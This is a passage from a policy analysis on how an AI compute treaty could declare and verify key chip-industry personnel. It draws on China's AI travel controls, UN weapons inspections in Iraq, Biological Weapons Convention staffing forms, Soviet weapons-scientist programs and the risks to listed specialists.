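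In practice, China seems to go further than the text of its rules. The Japanese export control center CISTEC's *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026) refers to reports that China had already barred the chief executive of the AI company Manus from leaving in March 2026, while Meta was trying to buy the company. In May, Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported that people doing advanced AI work at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval before going abroad. *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026) notes that academics, public employees and executives of state companies had faced similar controls for years. According to Business Today (2026), officials chose people by their importance to national technology priorities, not by job title alone.

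정 (2026), in *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한*, reports that by September the spouses and children of some AI and semiconductor executives also needed permission to travel. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, adds that the requirement applied even to short trips but was not a complete ban, and that officials planned to cover more people over time. Both articles summarize a Bloomberg report based on anonymous sources, so they do not confirm each other. It is unclear how many families the requirement affects.

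The government has to tell these people that they need approval and tell border officers whom to stop, so it almost certainly has a list of names. Because officials select people by importance, the list may include a valuable specialist with an ordinary job title whom a treaty definition would miss. It may also cover fab specialists much less thoroughly than AI specialists. The reports mention founders, senior researchers and executives, but give no sign that officials have included process-integration engineers or people who repair tools.

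### What a treaty could borrow

The most useful feature of these laws is that they define technology and people separately. Taiwan's list describes a manufacturing process, and a separate rule specifies which people working on it need approval. A treaty could likewise put the process threshold in a technical annex that experts update, and keep the definitions of roles in the main text. Changing the threshold from 14 to 20 nanometers would then cover more fabs without renegotiating the definition of a yield analyst.

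Under the American guidance, BIS treats each building as a separate facility, so a 14-nanometer fab and a 28-nanometer fab on the same campus count separately. If one building contains both kinds of production line, the controls apply to the whole building. Inspectors could apply this test using entry records from each door. The test is too narrow for a personnel declaration, because engineers in the older building could learn from colleagues next door and then move to a hidden site. The state should therefore also report anyone who regularly works in both buildings.

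A tax or border agency can sometimes connect records that an employer cannot. Song and Guan describe how Chinese officials may compare passport use, travel histories and household registrations to find people with more than one identity. Some recruits in earlier cases reportedly had two passports. A state that can make these comparisons could also use them to keep the same code for a specialist whose name or nationality changes. The verifier would still depend on that state's honesty and would need records from other countries to check it.

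### Why a state might keep its list to itself

A government that has identified its best chip specialists has good reason not to show the list to a rival, which could use it for recruitment or spying. South Korean companies were uneasy about giving such a list even to their own government, and China's travel controls suggest that China fears losing specialists' knowledge to the United States.

The list could also help the state cheat. Officials who know where every experienced etch and lithography engineer works could more easily choose a team for a hidden fab, and travel controls would help them keep it together. Those controls would also weaken the offer of asylum to whistleblowers and their families in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues. An engineer can hardly use that offer if his family needs permission to leave the country, and asking for permission might expose him. A treaty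 that relied on asylum would need a rule letting declared specialists and their families travel, which China, for one, would be unlikely to accept at present.

Coded entries would reduce the risk of recruitment only if each entry could describe many people. If a state reports that person 4417 has led process integration at a named fab since 2019, anyone in the industry can probably identify them. Wider categories, such as "integration engineer, 5 to 10 years' experience, northern region", hide people better but make it harder for the verifier to see that four people left the same team.

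One compromise is for the state to keep the list but be unable to change it undetected. Each quarter, it would give the verifier a digital fingerprint of every entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. The state would mix a secret random number into each fingerprint, because otherwise a rival could calculate the fingerprints of engineers it already knew about and see which were on the list. If inspectors later asked about an entry, the state would reveal it and its random number, and the verifier could confirm that nobody had changed the entry since the state submitted its fingerprint.

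Suppose a state reports 1,250 integration engineers, of whom 62 left during the year, and the verifier asks to see 20 of the 62 entries. If ten of those who left had really gone to a hidden fab, the 20 entries would have about a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. The state would reveal only 20 names and could not know in advance which ones. Inspectors would still have to recognize that person's cover story as false.

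Fingerprints cannot show that a list is complete. A state could leave an engineer out from the beginning, and the verifier would receive 1,249 valid codes instead of 1,250. Only other evidence, such as a payroll, an interview with a colleague or a patent, would reveal the omission. National law could also obstruct declarations, since a company might need consent to share personal data and officials might treat the names as a state secret. The treaty would therefore have to require each member to change its laws before the first declaration was due, so that a state could not sign and then cite privacy or secrecy rules as a reason not to declare.

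## Lists of people in earlier weapons inspections

UN weapons inspectors demanded a list of key personnel from Iraq shortly before the 2003 war. Resolution 1441, which the Security Council adopted in November 2002, entitled them to the names of everyone who worked, or had ever worked, on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programs. Few states would accept such a demand in a treaty, but Iraq had lost one war and faced the threat of another. Even so, its lists had large gaps, which the inspectors could recognize because they had been collecting names themselves since 1991.

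### How far down the hierarchy to go

Hans Blix headed UNMOVIC, the UN commission responsible for Iraq's chemical weapons, biological weapons and long-range missiles. The Acronym Institute's *Provisional Assessments of Iraq Weapons Declaration, December 19* (2002) includes his December 19 briefing to the Security Council. Blix had suggested that Iraq list people "in pyramid fashion", starting with the leaders of each program and continuing through managers, scientists, engineers and technicians. Iraq could leave out "the basic layer of workers". Two days before the briefing, a UN spokesman described a shorter list that would stop at scientists and engineers, according to a news agency report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn.

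*Interlinks Between Iraq's Weapons Programmes*, a chapter of UNMOVIC's own history, gives staff estimates for the chemical program that show how much this difference mattered.

| Where the list stops | People in Iraq's chemical program |
|---|---|
| Specialists with a PhD | 60 |
| Engineers | 260 |
| Technicians | 860 |
| Everyone directly involved, 1981 to 1991 | 1,500 to 2,000 |

Including technicians more than triples the list. In the chemical program, the technicians operated the equipment. A treaty could probably leave out a fab's equipment operators, but the technicians who repair its etching machines would be much harder to replace. A cutoff based on rank would treat both groups alike, so a chip declaration would have to define lower-level roles by task.

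Blix wanted the list partly to choose people for interviews and partly to learn where former biological weapons staff now worked. Iraqi officials had suggested that the inspectors were spying. Blix replied in *Notes for Briefing the Security Council* (January 2003) that the inspectors wanted to verify that people with dual-use skills were in peaceful jobs. Showing this would support Iraq's claim that its weapons programs had ended. Most of the value of a declaration of key chip personnel would likewise come from confirming that specialists were still doing ordinary work.

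### How the inspectors noticed the gaps

Iraq delivered its first list on December 28, 2002. It had more than 500 names, according to a joint statement published by the IAEA (2002), the UN's nuclear agency. Blix counted 117 people for chemical weapons, 120 for biological weapons and 156 for missiles, so the rest presumably belonged to the nuclear program. He called the response inadequate. The list omitted even people Iraq had named in its earlier declarations.

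*The Security Council, 27 January 2003* (Blix, 2003) compared the roughly 400 non-nuclear names Iraq had listed with more than 3,500 that the inspectors already had from interviews in the 1990s, documents and other sources. Iraq had listed about one in nine of them, and had since added some 80 more. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because some of the 3,500 could have been ordinary workers whom Blix had not asked Iraq to name.

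UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) makes a fairer comparison. Iraq had listed fewer than 132 experts, specialists and technicians for its entire chemical program. The inspectors' databases listed more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible positions in production at a single site, the Muthanna State Establishment. Iraq supplied another 183 names on March 14 (IAEA, 2003), four days before inspections ended. Even if none repeated an earlier name, Iraq's total for the whole program was still below the inspectors' figure for Muthanna.

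The commission's history gives a different total, about 200 people whom Iraq named, and does not explain the discrepancy. It adds that inspectors identified another 1,400 people from Muthanna's telephone directory, its scientific, production and financial reports, its correspondence, and records of meetings of the ruling Ba'ath party. The people who wrote these documents had little reason to leave anyone out, because they were not preparing a declaration for inspectors.

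Most of Iraq's lists also stopped in 1991, which made them nearly useless for finding where people worked in 2003. UNMOVIC therefore asked for employment records from 1998 onward. The main exception was a list of 685 people then working in Iraq's missile program. Iraq could lawfully build missiles with a range of up to 150 kilometers, which may be why it named these people more readily than its former chemical weapons staff. Nearly everyone in a chip declaration would also be doing lawful work, so a state might resist less than Iraq did.

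Although names were missing from Iraq's lists, American-led investigators found no weapons stockpiles after the invasion. In 2007, UNMOVIC's *Observations and Lessons Learned* concluded that much of what Iraq had declared after 1995 seemed accurate. Iraq may have omitted people to protect them, because its records were poor, or for some other reason. An incomplete list of lithography engineers would likewise justify questions, and might breach the treaty, but it would be weak evidence of an undeclared fab.

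### What could play the same part for chips

By 2002 the inspectors had a large archive, mostly from the inspections of 1991 to 1998. The verifier of a compute treaty would start with almost nothing comparable. UNMOVIC learned that a government can easily hide, destroy or forge documents, and that only papers held abroad, such as those of suppliers and foreign banks, may be out of its reach. Suppliers' records helped to expose Iraq's biological weapons program. According to UNMOVIC's *Fifteenth quarterly report* (2003), they showed that Iraq had bought certain equipment and large quantities of nutrients for growing bacteria. Iraq admitted in July 1995 that it had produced biological agents in bulk.

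For chips, the verifier would have to combine several kinds of record:

| Record | People it would help to find | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Engineers who develop lithography, etching and other process steps | Companies keep many process improvements secret |
| Papers and conference programs | Process developers and some yield analysts | An employer can stop its staff from publishing |
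| Equipment makers' training records | Field-service engineers and the fab's own equipment engineers | A state may control its domestic equipment makers |
| Professional networking profiles | People in any role, including managers | People write their own and can delete them |
| Safety-training and door-entry records | Everyone who works in the cleanroom | The fab itself holds them |

Training records are the closest equivalent to the suppliers' records in Iraq, because a foreign company often holds them. In the early 1980s, a supplier trained Iraqi staff to use an imported vaccine production line. Iraq's biological weapons program later drew on expertise at this plant and others. A list of the trainees would have given inspectors some people to ask about before they knew who had joined the program.

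Process-integration engineers are harder to find this way. They don't need an equipment maker's certificate, and much of their best work never becomes a patent or a paper. Networking profiles may be the best outside source for identifying them. A state planning to cheat could tell its engineers to delete their profiles, so the verifier would need copies from before the negotiations. The verifier would then hold data on many people who had never agreed to take part in arms control.

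A second source can also show roughly how complete a declaration is. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake from two separate catches:

estimated total = people declared × people found independently / people in both groups

Suppose a state declares 1,250 integration engineers and the verifier finds 200 in other records. If 160 of those 200 are also in the declaration, it covers about 80 percent of the state's integration engineers, and the true total is about 1,560. Before accusing the state of omissions, the verifier would have to rule out errors in matching names. Many Chinese engineers share a name when it is written in the Latin alphabet, and one engineer may appear under two spellings.

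The method assumes that people in the independent records are no more likely to be declared than anyone else. A cheating state could break this assumption by declaring every engineer with a patent or public profile and leaving out only those without one. All 200 would then match, and the estimate would be 1,250 however many people the state had hidden. The verifier therefore needs some records that the state cannot see or does not know the verifier has.

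Even without such deception, 200 matches out of 200 would not prove that the list was complete. At 95 percent confidence, up to 1.5 percent of the engineers, or about 19 people, could be missing from it. Multiplex, the chipmaker in the case study of process transfers, moved a process between fabs with a team of 20 to 30, only some of whom were integration engineers. This check could expose a badly incomplete declaration, but a state could still hide a team the size of Multiplex's.

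### Staff numbers without names

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention use a gentler system. Since 1987 they have exchanged annual forms, known as confidence-building measures, to reduce suspicion about each other's work. In 1991 they added a form on facilities that work on defenses against biological weapons. For each facility, a state reports:

- the total number of staff, and how many are military and how many civilian
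- the numbers of scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff
- the scientific disciplines of the scientists and engineers
- the approximate number of contractors
- the floor area of the laboratories at each level of biological containment
- the sources and amounts of funding

Other governments can learn from these answers how large a facility is, how much it depends on the military, and whether it is growing faster than its stated purpose would explain, but not who works there or how experienced the staff are. The form covers which disciplines are present but not how many people work in each. A fab that reported its engineers this way could move 50 people from test to process integration without changing any of its answers.

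The form also asks for the facility's publications from the past year, with their authors, so a reader can identify many of the scientists but few of the technicians. A version for the chip industry that asked for patents and papers would identify process developers in the same way but give only the number of field-service engineers.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, so the forms its members submit depend almost entirely on honesty. In most years, fewer than half of the members have submitted any. The Soviet Union took part when the exchange began in 1987, while it secretly employed tens of thousands of people in a biological weapons program. The staffing form covers only facilities that devote a substantial share of their resources to biological defense, so a small secret team inside a vaccine factory would not appear in the figures.

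A compute treaty could fix some of these faults by making the figures compulsory, dividing them by role and letting inspectors compare them with payrolls. But even a correct total would not show whether the right people had been counted. Iraq's first list had 120 names for its biological weapons program, and UNMOVIC later estimated that only about 100 people had been directly involved, of whom perhaps 25 were key. The number 120 alone would have looked complete, so inspectors needed the names to check whether those 25 were included.

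### Who counted as a weapons scientist

After the Soviet Union collapsed, other governments feared that its weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which paid these scientists to do civilian research. Its founding agreement gives priority to scientists and engineers with knowledge and skills related to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. This criterion is based on experience, so it could include a physicist who had left a weapons laboratory but would exclude an accountant who worked there.

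The test was hard to apply because administrators depended heavily on what applicants wrote about their own pasts. The US Department of Energy ran a similar program, Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. In December 2007 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported on 97 of the program's projects. Of the 6,453 participants, 3,472 (54 percent) had not claimed any experience with weapons of mass destruction. Those 3,472 people received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million paid to project staff. About 15 percent of all participants were born in 1970 or later, so they were 21 at most when the Soviet Union ended.

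These people had described their experience honestly, and the program paid them even though nothing in their declarations showed that they belonged to the group it was meant to help. Some may have been support staff whom the weapons scientists needed. But the institutes also had a reason to include as many people as possible, since each person brought in money, and some institutes used the program to attract young scientists.

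In a chip declaration, self-description would make the list too short instead of too long, because a state planning a hidden fab would want to leave people out and an engineer might play down past work to avoid years of questions from inspectors. The GAO could find people wrongly included by using forms and birth dates that the program already held, but there would be no form to audit for someone who never filled one in. Employers should therefore also report their engineers' experience, and inspectors should compare both accounts with training and process records.

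By 2007, many of the original Soviet weapons scientists had retired and their institutes had hired successors. If a treaty covered only people who had advanced fab experience before it took effect, its list would likewise shrink as they retired, while new engineers learned the same work. Adding people once they had two years of relevant experience would keep the list current.

### Whether a list endangers the people on it

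Being on a list could expose an engineer to recruitment, pressure from his own government, or violence. Iraq's scientists faced the first two. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* mentions a 2003 US Senate bill that would have given visas to scientists from the weapons programs. American officials also urged Blix to interview Iraqis abroad. According to RFE/RL (2002), he was uncomfortable with this and said he did not run a "defection agency".

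The pressure from Iraq's government was harder to see. UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003) says that inspectors asked 28 people for interviews without an official present. At first none agreed. Just before Blix returned to Baghdad in February, Iraq announced that three had changed their minds. Blix thought that some might have wanted a witness who could confirm that they had said nothing forbidden. By the time inspections ended, inspectors had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they requested, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*.

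Violence is the gravest risk, and Iran is the clearest example. Between January 2010 and January 2012, attackers killed four people whom the press linked to its nuclear program: Masoud Alimohammadi, Majid Shahriari, Darioush Rezaeinejad and Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a bomb attack on his car. In November 2020, gunfire killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom Western governments regarded as the head of Iran's past nuclear weapons work. Iran blamed Israel, which did not publicly claim these attacks. In June 2025, Israel openly killed more than ten nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, in air strikes.

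The Security Council had published the names of Abbasi and Fakhrizadeh in a sanctions list in March 2007. After Ahmadi Roshan's death, Iranian officials said he had recently met IAEA inspectors and suggested that UN bodies had leaked information about Iran's scientists. No public evidence has established such a leak. The four people killed between 2010 and 2012 were not on the 2007 list, so their attackers must have identified them some other way. Fakhrizadeh was already well known to foreign intelligence agencies.

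These cases show that states may kill specialists to slow a weapons program, though they do not show that an official list caused anyone's death. A government that feared another country's secret AI program could target chip engineers for the same reason. A declaration would add little danger for senior executives, whose names are often public, but it could add more for an integration engineer whom no foreign agency had noticed.

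The roles most useful to a verifier are also the ones an attacker would most want to target. Losing 20 of 10,000 equipment engineers would hardly affect a country's chip industry, but if only 100 people could do a particular job, losing 20 might delay the industry for years. A declaration would reveal how scarce the skill was and, if it contained names, who had it.

### Custody, codes and counts

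The simplest protection is to let very few people see the list. UNMOVIC's experience suggests this is difficult. Both UNMOVIC and UNSCOM, the UN commission it replaced, struggled to keep track of their files, and some of the inspectors' documents were lost or stolen. UNSCOM also relied on staff lent by national governments, which encouraged suspicion that the United States influenced its work. UNMOVIC hired most of its own staff and accepted intelligence from governments without giving any in return. It concluded that governments share little information until an agency restricts access to those who need it.

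A verifier can also reduce the damage from a leak by holding less information. UNMOVIC found that inspectors had asked for much information "just in case" and never used it. A chip declaration would not need home addresses or details of relatives. Names and work histories could be stored separately, so that a thief would have to break into both places. But a rival state might put great effort into stealing such a list, and engineers could not regain their anonymity after a leak.

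Coded identities limit what a thief could learn from the list, but they protect specialists less once inspections lead to interviews. Inspectors have to learn who a specialist is to interview them, and the employer will probably notice the meeting. Calling in several colleagues as well would make it less obvious whose entry had raised the question. Codes don't protect specialists from their own government, which holds the key and can threaten anyone who talks.

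Declaring only staff numbers is the safest option for the people concerned. A rival who stole the figures might learn where a skill was scarce, but an attacker would not learn whom to target. Staff numbers are also the easiest declaration for a cheating state to satisfy, since it can keep them steady by replacing the people who leave.

A treaty could use counts for most roles and coded entries only where the loss of a few specialists would worry the verifier. But those roles may have so few people that anyone in the industry could work out who each code represents. The state could keep the entries for those roles itself, give the verifier a digital fingerprint of them, and reveal only the ones that inspectors selected. The verifier would then have no complete list that could leak, but it would find it harder to compare the declaration with patents and training records. It could send the state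 a batch of names from those records, mixed with names of people in other jobs, and ask which ones the state had declared. The state would have to prove each answer from its fingerprinted entries, and the mixture would make it harder for the state to tell which engineers interested the verifier.
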